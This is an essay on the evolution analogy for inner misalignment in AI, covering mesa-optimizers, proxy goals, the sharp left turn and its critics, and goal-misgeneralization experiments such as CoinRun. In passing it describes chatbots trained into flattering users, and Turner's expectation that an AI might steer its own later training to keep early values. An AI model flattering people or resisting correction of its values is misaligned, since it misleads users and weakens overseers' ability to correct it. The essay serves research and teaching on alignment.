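# The evolution analogy for inner misalignment and its critics

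## The argument from natural selection to AI goals

The evolution analogy is an argument in AI safety about how an AI might come to have goals that its designers did not intend. Natural selection shaped human beings by a single standard, the spread of their genes, yet people pursue food, love and status for their own sake, and many use contraception. Some AI researchers conclude that a training process can push hard toward one goal and still produce a mind that pursues another. They call this gap inner misalignment, and several of them expect it to show when an AI's abilities leap beyond anything its training covered. The analogy is about how training shapes goals. Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety has made a different claim, that competing AIs will themselves undergo natural selection, which Boudry (2025) disputed in *The Selfish Machine*.

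### What the two processes select for

Most current AI systems are neural networks: large mathematical functions whose behaviour depends on a huge number of adjustable values, the weights. Developers do not set the weights by hand. They choose a measure of error, the loss, run the network on training data, and let an algorithm adjust the weights in small steps so that the loss falls. The usual algorithm is gradient descent. Hanada (2026), in *Deep Learning for Physicists*, explains it with a ball on dark ground. The height of the ground stands for the loss and the ball's position for the weights. Someone who can see nothing can still find a low point by letting the ball roll a little, stopping it, and repeating. In symbols, each weight $\theta_i$ changes by

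$$\Delta\theta_i = -\epsilon\,\frac{\partial J}{\partial \theta_i}$$

where $J$ is the loss and $\epsilon$, the learning rate, sets the size of the step. The ball may settle in a hollow that is not the lowest on the map. For the evolution analogy, though, what matters is that $J$ is the only term reflecting what the developers want, and $J$ normally depends on the network's outputs. (In reinforcement learning, where a system acts and receives a numerical reward, training pushes the reward up instead of pushing an error down.)

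Natural selection works without anyone choosing a measure of success. Organisms vary and pass on their genes, and genes whose effects lead to more copies of themselves become more common. Inclusive genetic fitness, or fitness for short, is how well an organism spreads its genes. It counts the organism's own offspring and its effect on relatives' offspring, weighted by relatedness, because relatives carry many of the same genes. In the essay *An Alien God*, Eliezer Yudkowsky, later one of the analogy's main proponents, gives the example of a gene that makes its bearer give up one unit of resources so that a brother gains three. The gene may spread because a brother shares half the bearer's genes, and half of three is more than one.

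### Base objectives and mesa-objectives

The standard vocabulary comes from Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019), in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*. They define an optimizer as a system that searches internally through possible outputs, plans or strategies for ones that score well on an objective the system itself represents. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle, but it is not an optimizer, because the person who designed it did the searching and the cap itself runs no search.

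Gradient descent is an optimizer in this sense, since it searches through possible weights. It is the base optimizer, and the criterion it selects by is the base objective. Its search may turn up a network that runs a search of its own, for instance by predicting the results of several plans and choosing among them. Such a network is a mesa-optimizer, and the goal by which it ranks its options is its mesa-objective. Programmers specify the base objective. Nobody specifies the mesa-objective, which is simply whatever goal the search found that gave good performance in training. Inner misalignment is a mismatch between the two. (Outer alignment is the separate problem of choosing a base objective that captures what the programmers intended.)

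Hubinger and colleagues illustrate their terms with evolution, where natural selection is the base optimizer and fitness is the base objective. Plants follow rules that selection has tuned and aren't trying to achieve anything. Human brains are mesa-optimizers because they plan, but few people plan to increase the frequency of their genes in the population. Someone who decides against having children may do very well by their own goals even though their fitness is very low.

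Why would training produce an optimizer at all, when it could produce a large collection of well-tuned habits? Hubinger and colleagues answer with a toy model. Suppose the world contains $N$ kinds of situation, each of which calls for a completely different policy. The base optimizer has a total of $P$ bits of optimization to spend. It can spend $f(x)$ of them on a network able to do $x$ bits of optimization for itself, on the spot, and must spread the rest over all $N$ situations. Each situation then receives

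$$\frac{P - f(x)}{N} + x$$

bits in total. As $N$ grows, the first term shrinks and the second does not. If $f$ is smooth and rises ever more steeply, the best choice of $x$ is where $f'(x) = N$: it pays to build more search into the network until one further bit would cost $N$ bits of training effort, and a more varied world raises that ceiling. The authors concede that the model makes many questionable simplifications. They also thought it hard to check whether a given network is a mesa-optimizer, partly because nobody has a precise general definition of "optimizer".

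Granting that a mesa-optimizer exists, and that it acts optimally given its own goal, the relation between the two objectives comes down to two lines:

$$\theta^* = \arg\max_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}\big(O_{\text{base}}(\pi_\theta)\big)$$

$$\pi_\theta = \arg\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}\big(O_{\text{mesa}}(\pi \mid \theta)\big)$$

In the lower line, a network with weights $\theta$ adopts the policy $\pi_\theta$, a rule for what to do in each situation, that it estimates will score best on its own objective $O_{\text{mesa}}$. In the upper line, training settles on the weights $\theta^*$ whose policy scores best on $O_{\text{base}}$. The mesa-objective does not appear in the upper line because the base optimizer selects weights only by the behaviour they produce. Two networks with different objectives therefore get identical scores if they behave identically in training.

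### A worked example

The scores in this table are invented, on a scale from 0 to 10.

| Food | Sweetness | Contribution to fitness |
|---|---|---|
| Honey | 9 | 8 |
| Ripe figs | 7 | 6 |
| Starchy root | 3 | 4 |
| Bitter leaves | 1 | 1 |
| Calorie-free sweetener (new) | 10 | 0 |

Two foragers in a world with only the first four foods could have different motives. One always eats the sweetest food available, while the other works out which available food would most improve its fitness and eats that. They would make the same choice from any subset of the four, because the foods rank in the same order in both columns. Natural selection acts on what the foragers eat, so it cannot favour one motive over the other.

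Once the environment includes the sweetener, the sweetness-seeker picks it over honey and gains 0, while the other forager gains 8. The sweetness-seeker is still as good at finding the sweetest item available. Sweetness was a proxy, a feature that correlated with the base objective in the old environment and that the forager pursues instead of that objective. The sweetener introduced a distribution shift, a change between the situations that shaped the forager and the ones it now meets, so sweetness no longer reliably indicates a gain in fitness.

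Hubinger and colleagues describe an AI version. An agent learns to navigate mazes and earns reward for reaching a door, and every door in training is red. In a new maze with blue doors and some red objects that are not doors, the agent may go to a door, or it may competently navigate to the red objects. In the second case, they call the agent pseudo-aligned, because its goal matched the base objective on the training data but not in the new maze.

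More varied mazes would fix that case, but another of their examples is harder to fix. Pressing a button always turns on a lamp ten seconds later, and reward depends on the lamp. Because of the delay, an observer could work out from the data that the light earns the reward and pressing does not. But an agent that wants button presses and an agent that wants light will both press as often as they can, so training that scores only their behaviour cannot separate them.

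### Why selection might favour proxies

In the food example, the proxy is no worse a goal than fitness itself. Hubinger and colleagues argue that a proxy can be better, because it saves computation. A creature that cared only about fitness would have to infer from what it observed that eating, cooperating and avoiding pain all help its genes to spread. That takes effort, and mistakes can be harmful. If selection builds in these wants directly, the brain can skip that reasoning and use its capacity to get food. Their extreme example is a child with no built-in aversion to pain, who would have to learn not to stub its toe by realising that doing so slightly lowers its chance of reproducing twenty years later.

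This pre-computation helps only where the link between proxy and base objective is fairly stable. The link need not be perfect, since a rough proxy can still perform better overall if it frees enough computation for better planning. On this account, the pressure toward proxies should grow with the complexity of the environment, because complex environments have more computation to save and more candidate proxies.

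Simplicity also favors goals other than the base objective. Many more goals agree with the base objective in training than agree with it everywhere, and some of the goals that agree only in training will probably be simpler to encode. Early humans could sense food and pain directly, but they had no evidence that DNA existed, so caring about genes would have required an innate model of genetics. That model would also have had to fit within the limited information DNA can carry, a constraint the paper notes deep learning does not share.

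Another argument concerns the order in which a network's parts develop. Gradient descent improves a network step by step, building on what is already there. To pursue a proxy, the network needs a model of how its actions affect the proxy. To pursue the base objective, it may need that model and another linking the proxy to the base objective. In that case, it would become competent at pursuing the proxy first. Proponents of this argument accept that such a system might become properly aligned later, which leaves open how much further training would close the gap between the proxy and the base objective.

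All of this is theory, and the paper includes no experiments to support it. The strength of the pre-computation argument depends on how much computation is saved. A child in the Pleistocene would have needed a prohibitive amount, but a network whose training data includes plain descriptions of what its developers want might need far less.

### From illustration to prediction

The comparison with evolution is older than the 2019 paper. Yudkowsky's early essay *Thou Art Godshatter* imagines agents who care only about fitness. They have sex only to reproduce, eat because they have reasoned that reproduction requires food, and would give up candy if it became harmful. Researchers later discussed "optimization daemons", a term that came out of conversations about humans and evolution. Hubinger and colleagues hoped to replace the term, partly because it encouraged people to picture machines as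 human.

In a footnote, they warn that the biology is more complicated than their account and that they do not expect the comparison with evolution to survive intense scrutiny. They present it as "an evocative analogy (and, to some extent, an existence proof)" and base their case for concern on the arguments about search, proxies and training.

By 2022, the analogy had become much more important to the argument. Yudkowsky's *AGI Ruin*, which appears on the website of his employer, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), lists reasons to expect that advanced AI would kill everyone. In item 16, he argues that even very hard training on an exact loss function does not give an AI an inner representation of that function that it keeps pursuing when conditions change. His evidence is humans, "the only case we know about". He also sees deep theoretical reasons to expect the same of AI,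 since the first solutions that a realistic search finds will behave well outwardly without having the matching goal inside. He considers this enough, on its own, to defeat any proposal that assumes training on a simple concept yields a system that wants that concept.

Item 16 mostly asserts those theoretical reasons rather than explaining them, but Item 21 of the same list gives one. Training corrects false beliefs because they lead to bad predictions, but it doesn't correct a goal that agrees with the loss on every training case and departs from it elsewhere.

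Nate Soares, also of MIRI, made evolution "the central analogy" of an essay published the same year. He argues that apes ate because they were hungry and had sex because it felt good, and that they lacked the abstract reasoning to do either for the sake of fitness. Humans can see how these acts relate to fitness, but that hasn't changed what they want. They invented condoms, and they would resist anyone who tried to replace their enjoyment of a good meal with a calculation about genes. Soares points out that clever people are often eager to make their beliefs more accurate but not comparably eager to replace their desires with explicit fitness maximization. On this view, understanding the base objective does nothing to make a mind adopt it. Soares uses this argument to support his prediction of a "sharp left turn", a point at which an AI's abilities generalize far beyond training but its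 alignment does not.

Yudkowsky and Soares brought the argument to a general audience in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. *Brittle Unpredictable Proxies*, part of their online supplement, opens with the example of a squirrel hoarding nuts. A squirrel could in principle do this as part of a plan to survive the winter and breed in spring, but such a plan needs a sophisticated brain, and the squirrel's ancestors had to get through the winter without one. Selection produced an urge to hoard instead. Taste buds evolved in a similar way, because it was easier for genes to link sugar to an existing reward system than to build in a concept of nutrition. The supplement also cites studies of beavers, which plug holes at the sound of running water and ignore visible leaks that engineers have made silent.

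The two authors then apply the argument to AI. They write that gradient descent tends to select whatever mechanism most easily produces more useful behaviour right away, even if it builds in unintended drives. In their example, AI companies wanted chatbots that help people, but got chatbots with something like an urge to praise users, sometimes to the point of feeding a user's psychosis. This example is weaker support than it looks. The supplement acknowledges that training often reinforced flattery, so a flattering chatbot may be doing just what the base objective rewarded. In the 2019 vocabulary, that would be a failure of outer alignment, whereas the evolution analogy is about inner alignment.

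Yudkowsky and Soares do not expect AIs to end up with human-like desires. In another part of the supplement, *Deep Differences Between AIs and Evolved Species*, they argue that love and friendship depended on features of human evolution that gradient descent lacks. They carry over from the human case only the gap between the training target and the resulting goal, and the difficulty of predicting that goal. Robin Hanson, reviewing the book on his blog Overcoming Bias, took unpredictability to be the core of the argument. On his reading, knowing what selected a mind is little help in predicting what it will want in other settings, and few people could have predicted that humans would like ice cream, sucralose or sex with contraception.

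The analogy has since become ordinary teaching material. In lecture notes of November 2026 for third- and fourth-year students, Hanada, a physicist at Queen Mary University of London, used humans as the "famous example" of a mesa-optimizer whose goals diverged from the objective that shaped it. Hanada writes that nothing guarantees a network's objective will match its loss function, because the two only have to agree on the training data.

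### Three strengths of the claim

These authors use the same example to make quite different claims. The weakest is that optimizing a system for one thing can produce a system that pursues another. Hubinger and colleagues take the analogy no further than this in their footnote, and Hanada takes it about as far. One real case is enough to establish this claim, but some critics deny that humans are such a case.

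In item 16, Yudkowsky claims that mismatch is likely, or close to certain, when developers train a capable AI by present methods. Human evolution is only one case, so it can't show how often mismatch occurs. Whether humans are good evidence for the claim depends on why natural selection produced proxy goals in them, and on whether the same causes operate in gradient descent.

Soares also claims that mismatch appears suddenly as ability grows. On the Clearer Thinking podcast in October 2025, he described a taste for sweet and fatty food that led people to eat healthily until they could manufacture Oreos and Doritos. A small difference between what people pursued and what had helped their ancestors became a large one after a "technological upgrade". Someone could think mismatch very likely and still reject this claim about its timing. If mismatched goals tend to show up early, in systems too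 weak to do much harm, developers would have a chance to find and correct them.

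## Whether humans count as misaligned with natural selection

Every version of the analogy starts from the premise that natural selection shaped people for fitness, but they pursue other things. Some critics deny that fitness was ever a goal people could fail to meet, and others think people have met it fairly well.

### Carrying out adaptations

The premise is older than the AI argument. In the 1980s many researchers studied animal behaviour by asking how it maximized fitness in the animal's present circumstances. Robin Dunbar, for example, suggested in 1988 that varied social systems might all express one deep rule, such as "Maximize the number of offspring you rear to maturity". Tooby and Cosmides (1990), in *The Past Explains the Present*, argued that this approach had the causes wrong. An organism inherits its genes from ancestors that lived in past environments, so today's conditions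 had no part in designing it. If its behaviour raises its fitness now, it does so because the present still resembles the past in the respects its mechanisms depend on.

They attribute the mistake to a habit of thought. Selection works by feedback, which makes it look like goal-seeking, and people then take "evolution's goal" to be the organism's own. Brains do contain some goal-seeking systems, but their goals are things like staying warm or protecting an infant. Someone who saw people as fitness-maximizers would ask how a woman raises her fitness by salting her eggs. Someone who held the rival view would ask what mechanism makes people like salt, and how that mechanism fitted the body's needs and the supply of salt in the Pleistocene. Evolutionary psychologists sum up the rival view by calling organisms adaptation-executers rather than fitness-maximizers.

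That supports much of the analogy, but some of the same psychologists doubt that any computational system could work by pursuing a goal like "have as many offspring as possible". If they are right, people's lack of this goal is weak evidence about goals that a mind could actually have.

### A modest claim and a strong one

After several people disputed the premise, Soares wrote a later essay separating claims that he thought they were conflating. The modest claim is that people do not literally optimize for fitness and regularly trade it off against other things they value. He extends his earlier example of the good meal to the enjoyment of beautiful scenery. He expects that almost nobody would trade that enjoyment for a module that served their genes better, even if they were also made attractive enough to compensate for any mates put off by the loss. A fitness-maximizer would accept the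 trade. He also asks whether parents would feel that nearly everything of value was gone if their children moved from biological bodies to silicon and no longer had genomes.

He grants that probably no small change to human psychology would greatly raise fitness, since selection would already have produced such a change. This doesn't weaken the modest claim, which is about what people want, not how well their wants serve their genes.

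The strong claim is that an AI whose objectives included goodness only the way human values include fitness would produce a poor future. Human values partly overlap with fitness, since people care about children, but Soares argues that this kind of overlap would not be enough. Two similar standards often recommend very different things when someone optimizes hard for one of them, because the best outcome by a given standard tends to be an extreme one. A powerful AI might find its own equivalent of contraception, a way to get what it values while leaving out what people valued.

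The human case supports this less directly. No person has ever had the power to remake the world around one desire, so nobody has seen how far human desires would diverge from fitness with that power. Soares also describes the reply that a real AI would have limited capacity and live among other agents, and that these pressures might make it fair and honest, much as they did with humans. He calls this wishful thinking but defers his argument.

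### Fitness as a measure of selection

Kaj Sotala, who writes on AI and psychology, disputes that selection has ever had a single target. He argues that fitness measures how strongly selection acts on a trait, and that what selection favours keeps changing. It may favour bacteria that produce a toxin and its antidote, and later favour bacteria that produce neither. Sotala compares this to rewarding a Go-playing program for winning until it wins reliably, then for losing, then for winning again. It would not be surprising if such a program had no stable goal of winning. *Concepts of fitness and selection* supports his view of fitness. It argues that under each of four definitions of the term, fitness measures the intensity of selection, which explains why biologists can state the basic theory without using the word "fitness".

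Sotala adds that people have largely kept the drives that selection gave them. They still seek status, explore, make art and want children. He accepts that a drive can persist after the conditions that made it useful are gone, and that an AI's behaviour might therefore shift in a new setting. He rejects the further inference that the behaviour will become unrecognizable.

In a long reply, one commenter accepts nearly all of the biology but still defends the analogy. The commenter concedes that "fitness is the objective" is sloppy shorthand, but points out that the traits selection favours are not random. Whether birds spare the lighter moths or the darker ones, the moths that spread are the ones that survive and reproduce. Another commenter gives the example of a species that moves between cold and warm places. Selection favours long fur and then short fur, but throughout it favours the rule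 "long fur in the cold, short fur in the warmth". Fitness is in effect an enormous collection of such rules, too large for any brain to hold. On this view, evolution could select for fitness "itself" only by selecting for whatever matched it in the conditions of the time, and simple drives matched it well enough.

The long reply also disputes how reassuring the old drives are. Some drives, such as breathing, more or less specify the behaviour, but others, such as curiosity or the fear of death, leave a person to work out what to do. The same drive can therefore lead to radically new actions when circumstances change. For most of history nobody could eradicate a disease, but people eventually built laboratories and international organizations and wiped out smallpox without any new motive.

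Sotala answers that ancient people would have understood the smallpox campaign and probably cheered for it. An AI that extended its original values in the same way might do things its developers never imagined, and the developers might still be pleased. I think this is where the disagreement lies.

However, his test compares modern people with their ancestors, who were not doing the selecting. In the analogy, the developers take the place of natural selection. The smallpox campaign pleased people whether or not it helped anyone pass on their genes.

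### Success by numbers

Another objection is that fitness was the target and humans have met it. Jacob Cannell argues this in *Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)*, where he measures evolution's success by the number of copies of human genes. There are now about 8.3 billion people, by the UN projections in Statistics Times' *Demographics of World* (2026), and Cannell puts humanity more than ten thousand times above what one would expect of a typical great ape species. He considers whether individuals think about fitness a detail of the design. In his view, misalignment would have meant extinction, and the evidence for it would be the ruins of earlier species that became too clever to reproduce. Nobody has found such ruins, but nobody has found any earlier technological species at all, so the record consists of one case. Cannell also concedes that people could only be around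 to examine that record if their own ancestors had avoided extinction.

Commenters replied that selection does not increase the number of genes. It increases a gene's share relative to its rivals, and the two can come apart. Their example is a gene A whose carriers have slightly more offspring than other members of the species, but which lowers everyone's reproduction as it spreads. Let $p$ be the share of the population with A, let carriers leave $1+s$ times as many offspring as non-carriers, and let $g(p)$ be the average number left by a non-carrier. Ignoring the complications of sex, A's share in the next generation is

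$$p' = \frac{p(1+s)\,g(p)}{p(1+s)\,g(p) + (1-p)\,g(p)} = \frac{p(1+s)}{1+sp}$$

The harm to the species, $g(p)$, cancels out. A spreads until everyone has it, while the population changes each generation by a factor of $g(p)(1+sp)$. With invented values of $s = 0.1$ and $g(p) = 1 - 0.3p$, the population is stable without A and shrinks by 23% per generation once A is universal.

Cannell answers that such a gene may die out with its species, so selection among groups and species works against it. The commenters think this force is real but much weaker than selection within a gene pool. They also object to inferring what a search was for from its most striking outcome, because anyone who does this can never find a case of misalignment.

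Katja Grace argues in *Have we really forsaken natural selection* that natural selection in the broadest sense favours whatever tends to exist, and that humanity has a decent chance of lasting a very long time and spreading through the galaxy, even if it doesn't spread its genes especially well. One reply is that this is group selection under another name, because the Price equation, a general formula for how selection changes a population, has no term for total existence. Another reply seems more damaging to the reassurance in her argument, because survival and expansion help with almost any goal. A species with quite different aims would pursue them too, and an AI could be good at surviving without doing what its developers wanted.

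Past success may also be weak evidence of what will happen after technology changes further. The UN's *World Population Prospects 2024* (2024) put global fertility at 2.25 births per woman, down from 3.31 in 1990. About 2.1 keeps a population stable. The UN expected the population to grow from 8.2 billion in 2024 to a peak of around 10.3 billion in the mid-2080s. The economists Jesús Fernández-Villaverde and Patrick Norrick expect the peak sooner. In their abstract, reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *The Economics of a Shrinking World* (2026), they write that humanity is probably already below replacement fertility. Aris (2026), in *Global fertility rates fall below the replacement rate for the first time*, reports that their paper puts the peak at 2056.

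Some of Cannell's commenters expect selection to correct the fall in fertility, as groups that have more children replace those that have fewer. That could happen over many generations. So far, though, Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick find the fall concentrated in low- and middle-income countries and among poorer and less educated women. Many of these women are people the commenters expected to keep having large families. Of the trends Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick estimated for 236 countries, 219 point downward and none is levelling off.

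### Traits, molecules and family size

One critic, writing in 2026, thinks the analogy's proponents have misdescribed what selection propagates. In the critic's view, it propagates inherited traits, which organisms pass on by having offspring who carry them, rather than copies of a DNA molecule. If selection favoured copies of the molecule, organisms could do very well by packing spare genomes into every cell, which would take few resources. They don't, and human red blood cells even discard their nuclei. The critic argues that most people want a future populated by people like themselves, which makes them at least partly aligned. This weakens Soares's silicon example, because children who kept their parents' traits in another medium might still count as a success. It weakens the modest claim less, since people who want descendants also want many other things and often put those first.

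The critic also suggests that a stronger urge to reproduce might have left fewer people alive today. Humans' actual drives led to industrial civilization, and with it a population explosion. People more devoted to having babies might never have industrialized. A commenter objected that nobody can define or measure that alternative history, but the number of babies people have now can be measured, and it is far above chance and far below the possible maximum. The critic agreed that the claim about population was the most speculative part of the argument.

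A narrower version of the idea is open to testing. Perhaps small families pay off later, because parents can invest more in each child and the advantage eventually produces more descendants. Researchers long tended to assume that behaviour in industrial societies does not maximize fitness, according to *The Reproductive Ecology of Industrial Societies, Part I*, and this may be partly why they studied those societies less. Goodman, Koupil and Lawson (2012), in *Low fertility increases descendant socioeconomic position but reduces long-term fitness*, had the records to check. They followed 13,672 people born at Uppsala University Hospital in Sweden between 1915 and 1929, and traced their registered descendants to the end of 2009. For each cohort member they estimated

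$$F = \sum_d r_d\,v_d$$

where $r_d$ is the relatedness of descendant $d$ (one half for a child, a quarter for a grandchild, and so on) and $v_d$ is the number of further children that descendant could expect to have at 2009 Swedish rates.

Small families brought social advantages but not more descendants. Cohort members who grew up in families of one or two children had school marks a third of a standard deviation higher than those from families of seven or more. They were also more likely to enter university and had higher incomes. Weaker versions of these advantages reached later generations. Yet estimated fitness rose in a nearly straight line with the number of children cohort members had, without flattening even for the largest families (correlation 0.84). Part of that correlation is built in, since people can't have grandchildren without having children, but a hidden benefit of small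 families should still have made the line curve. The number of children that maximized estimated fitness was far above the cohort's average of 1.7.

This is one generation from one part of Sweden, and Goodman and colleagues had no genetic data. The study also cannot show what a more fertile humanity would have achieved over thousands of years. But it does count against the idea that modern parents are serving their genes indirectly. One explanation the study discusses fits the analogy closely. People may have evolved to strive for wealth and status because these used to predict surviving children, and may now limit their families to get more of both. Status would then be a proxy in the same way that sweetness was for the forager. The explanation is not settled, and *The cultural evolution of fertility decline* still lists whether low fertility is adaptive as an unresolved question in the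 field.

### Which yardstick fits the AI case

Humans are a success so far if measured by population, though that population is expected to peak. Members of the Swedish cohort, however, left far fewer descendants than they could have. Conscious aims are harder to assess. Cannell points to aristocrats preoccupied with their bloodlines as people who deliberately pursued something like fitness, and many parents want children very much. Even that desire can fade quickly. Thompson, in *The Global Fertility Crisis Is Worse Than You Probably Think*, cites survey data from China in which the share of young women with no desire for children rose from about 5% in 2012 to 47% in 2023. Someone who wants two children, has them and stops has also satisfied a desire for children without maximizing fitness.

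Whether AI is better compared to a whole species or to a single individual depends on how many AIs there are and how power is spread among them. Cannell expects many systems, each at least slightly aligned with humanity, whose differences average out as they do across a species. He accepts that the comparison to a species fails if one system suddenly takes over. That would be like a single medieval person gaining magical control of the world, and the outcome would depend on what that person wanted. Cannell put the chance that such a world would still score reasonably well on fitness at between 50% and 90%, which he called a high risk of doom.

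## Whether the comparison applies to networks trained by gradient descent

Several critics accept that people pursue proxies instead of fitness, but doubt that gradient descent shares whatever caused this. Much of their case depends on which part of human history they compare to AI training.

### Two mappings

Hubinger and colleagues matched natural selection with gradient descent and the human brain with the trained network. Steven Byrnes, who studies the safety of brain-like AI, and Quintin Pope, an alignment researcher, prefer to match the genome with the code that sets up training, and training itself with the learning a brain does within its lifetime.

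| Human history | Evolution as training | Genome as code |
|---|---|---|
| Natural selection | Gradient descent | Developers' trial and error with training set-ups |
| Genome | No separate counterpart | Training code, including the reward function |
| Within-lifetime learning | No separate counterpart | Gradient descent |
| Adult brain | Trained network | Trained network |

Both mappings pair the adult brain with the trained network, but they differ on what shaped the brain. Most objections concern the two middle rows.

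### The DNA funnel

Natural selection acts on genes, which guide the growth of a brain and equip it with circuits that make some experiences rewarding. The brain then learns from experience, and selection never adjusts its connections directly. Hubinger and colleagues called this route "the information funnel of DNA". Gradient descent has no such funnel, because it adjusts a network's weights directly. Pope compares evolution's position to trying to land a plane at a particular airport by shaping its fuselage before takeoff, without knowing where the airport is. If the funnel is why people ended up with drives that only roughly track reproductive fitness, a process without one might get closer to its target.

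In item 15 of *AGI Ruin*, on MIRI's website, Yudkowsky predicts that readers will raise this objection by saying gradient descent "has less of an information bottleneck". He answers that such readers give great weight to cases in which no outer process produced a general intelligence, and little to the one case in which one did. On the Bankless podcast, he suggested that the bottleneck had been an advantage because it forced natural selection to find simpler solutions. Pope replied that gradient descent also has a strong bias toward simple solutions, and that he saw no reason to expect evolution's bias to be stronger.

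Yudkowsky's answer explains why the human case deserves attention, but it doesn't show that the funnel was irrelevant to its outcome. There is only one such case, so nobody can test whether the mismatch would go away without the funnel. However, gradient descent's access to every weight doesn't give it access to goals. It still can't separate two goals that lead to the same behaviour in training, so the absence of the funnel removes only one cause of proxies.

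### Concepts in the training data

Early humans had no concept of fitness, so selection could not attach their desires to it. A language model's training data, by contrast, is full of people explaining what they value. Joe Carlsmith, who has written a series of essays on the alignment problem, points out that a model has to understand words like "honesty" and "harmlessness" very early in its development. He thinks this makes those concepts more likely to shape its motivations, though he grants that a system can understand a concept without caring about it.

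One commenter replies to this argument that our ancestors did understand the idea of having grandchildren. A desire for as many surviving grandchildren as possible would have tracked fitness much better than the mix of desires people actually have, yet selection did not make it people's main desire. The commenter likes the thought of having two grandchildren more than having none, but likes the thought of a hundred less than two, and says that wanting to read books affects an ordinary day far more than wanting grandchildren does.

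The commenter suggests several reasons why selection did not give people a stronger desire for grandchildren. People may not have had the time or foresight to plan for them, selection had to adapt existing machinery, and perhaps no small genetic change would have strengthened that one desire. Most of these reasons could also apply to neural networks, though weights shape concepts more directly than genes shape thoughts. The commenter therefore expects training to produce a cluster of proxies around the intended target, perhaps somewhat tighter than the one evolution produced.

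The person who made the original argument replied that selection needs more than a concept to work on. People would also have had to act on plans for grandchildren and succeed, and some genetic change would have had to make such planning more common. This may well explain the missing desire, but it also weakens the original argument, because training data full of human values supplies the concept without guaranteeing the other conditions.

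### Separate training runs

Proponents of the analogy often describe humans as having been trained in the ancestral environment and deployed in the modern one. Pope argues in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* that this never happened, because nobody alive today grew up in the Pleistocene. Every brain starts learning afresh and keeps learning from its own surroundings, so an ancestral forager and a modern office worker are two training runs of similar code on different data. Two such systems will usually differ more than a single system does when it moves from one setting to another. The gap between ancestral and modern behaviour would then lead us to overestimate how much a trained network's behaviour should change on new inputs.

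Pope argues that people acquire a taste for ice cream through their own learning. Genes provide circuits that make sugar and fat rewarding. When someone eats ice cream, these circuits respond, and the person becomes more inclined to seek it out. Selection had no chance to remove this reward, because there was no ice cream in the ancestral environment. AI developers, by contrast, can withhold a reward. Pope's advice is simply not to reward AIs for bad actions, though he concedes that this is not easy. Developers often train one model to supply the rewards for another, and they don't know exactly what the first model will reward.

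The argument works best for a network whose weights stay fixed after training. An AI that keeps learning while people use it is more like the person eating ice cream for the first time, because it may be reinforced in situations that nobody planned.

*The Standard Analogy* is a fictional dialogue in which an optimist and a pessimist about AI debate how much developers can control. The optimist says that natural selection gave very sparse feedback, only on which genes spread, whereas developers can supply billions of examples of the outputs they want. The pessimist replies that a system trained this way has been optimized to seem good to the people training it. He also cites breeders who selected the hens that laid the most eggs in each coop and got aggressive hens that made their neighbours less productive. The optimist answers that this result would surprise only a breeder who hadn't thought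 carefully about what the selection rewarded. They agree that outcomes depend on such details but disagree about whether people can work them out in time.

### The story of Ev

Byrnes shares Pope's mapping but draws a more worrying conclusion. He imagines Ev, a designer with godlike powers but limited foresight, who creates humans 100,000 years ago and wants them to have high fitness. She gives them a learning algorithm and writes their drives herself, including an aversion to injury and a liking for sweet food that depends on hunger. She tests groups of them in Africa, adjusts the design until they do well, then leaves and returns in 2025.

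Ev knew exactly what she wanted and didn't have to work through the bottleneck of DNA, but people's behavior still surprises her. She gave them an urge to explore and to enjoy views from high places, which helped them find resources and spot threats. Now they sit indoors exploring the landscapes of video games. Some take drugs to suppress the hunger she designed, and others take hormones to prevent pregnancy.

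Byrnes argues that if people someday replaced DNA with a sturdier molecule, Ev would not have predicted it, and that developers who choose an AI's rewards with care may be surprised in the same way. He doesn't say whether she would be pleased. She is fictional, and many different aims could have led her to the same design, so she might be indifferent or horrified, depending on what she had wanted.

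However, unlike Ev, who was away for 100,000 years, developers can inspect a system's internals, run spot checks and correct it while it works. Byrnes agrees that close supervision makes a big difference, but he doubts that testing before release can give much confidence about a system that keeps finding new ideas and options. His story therefore applies better to AIs that work on their own for long periods than to a chatbot answering one question at a time.

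### Human reward and human values

Alex Turner, another alignment researcher, thinks the comparison with evolution should be replaced by a comparison with how the brain's reward circuitry relates to the values a person learns. The brain, like an AI, learns through many small local updates, partly by predicting what comes next and partly by reinforcement. Researchers can also study billions of people, but only one case of evolution. Turner accepts that brains differ from AI systems in ways that weaken the evidence, but argues that evolution differs even more in nearly all of these ways.

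These cases do not show learners adopting their training signal as a goal. Many people don't want to take cocaine, even though it would strongly stimulate their reward circuits. In this sense, Turner considers human values to be failures of inner alignment, but he doesn't see that as bad news. An AI that mainly valued its own reward would not value people. He describes reward as a chisel that shapes how a system thinks, and he thinks it is a mistake to treat reward as a statement of the goal the system should end up with.

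If Turner is right, a mismatch between reward and values is normal, and developers need to know which rewards, given in which situations, lead to which values. Reinforcement within a lifetime has produced human values, and nobody can show that another method has. But nobody can yet describe the brain's reward system in enough detail to copy it. Turner also expects that if a capable AI comes to care about something early in training, it will steer its later training so that it keeps caring about it. Whether this helped or hurt developers would depend on whether the early value was good.

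### Agents that learned the wrong goal

Experiments on AI systems avoid the choice of mapping. The best-known early one is in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021), and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* still uses it to explain how an AI can learn an unintended goal. In the video game CoinRun, an agent starts at the left of a level and earns a reward by reaching a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end. When the researchers moved it, the agent still avoided obstacles competently but generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

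Langosco and colleagues wanted to separate this from mere incompetence. They say that a goal has misgeneralized when an agent earns little reward in the new environment and, on average over the paths $\tau$ it takes there,

$$p_{\text{agt}}(\tau) > p_{\text{dev}}(\tau)$$

The left side is the probability of the path if the agent is pursuing some reward, and the right side is its probability if the agent is following a rule with no goal.

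Agents in the new levels sometimes touch the coin by accident. *CoinRun* (2023) reports that an agent trained on 100,000 levels got the coin in 59.13% of test levels, against 55.50% for a baseline agent, and suggests that the small difference may only reflect skill at avoiding monsters and lava.

Langosco and colleagues found that placing the coin at random in just 2% of training levels greatly improved the learned goal. A replication in *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) varied the coin's position only within the last fifth of the level, and the agent learned to reach coins placed anywhere. But in another of the 2021 experiments, an agent trained to find cheese in the top right corner of a maze kept heading for that corner when the researchers varied the cheese's position nearby, and stopped only when they varied it over quite a large area.

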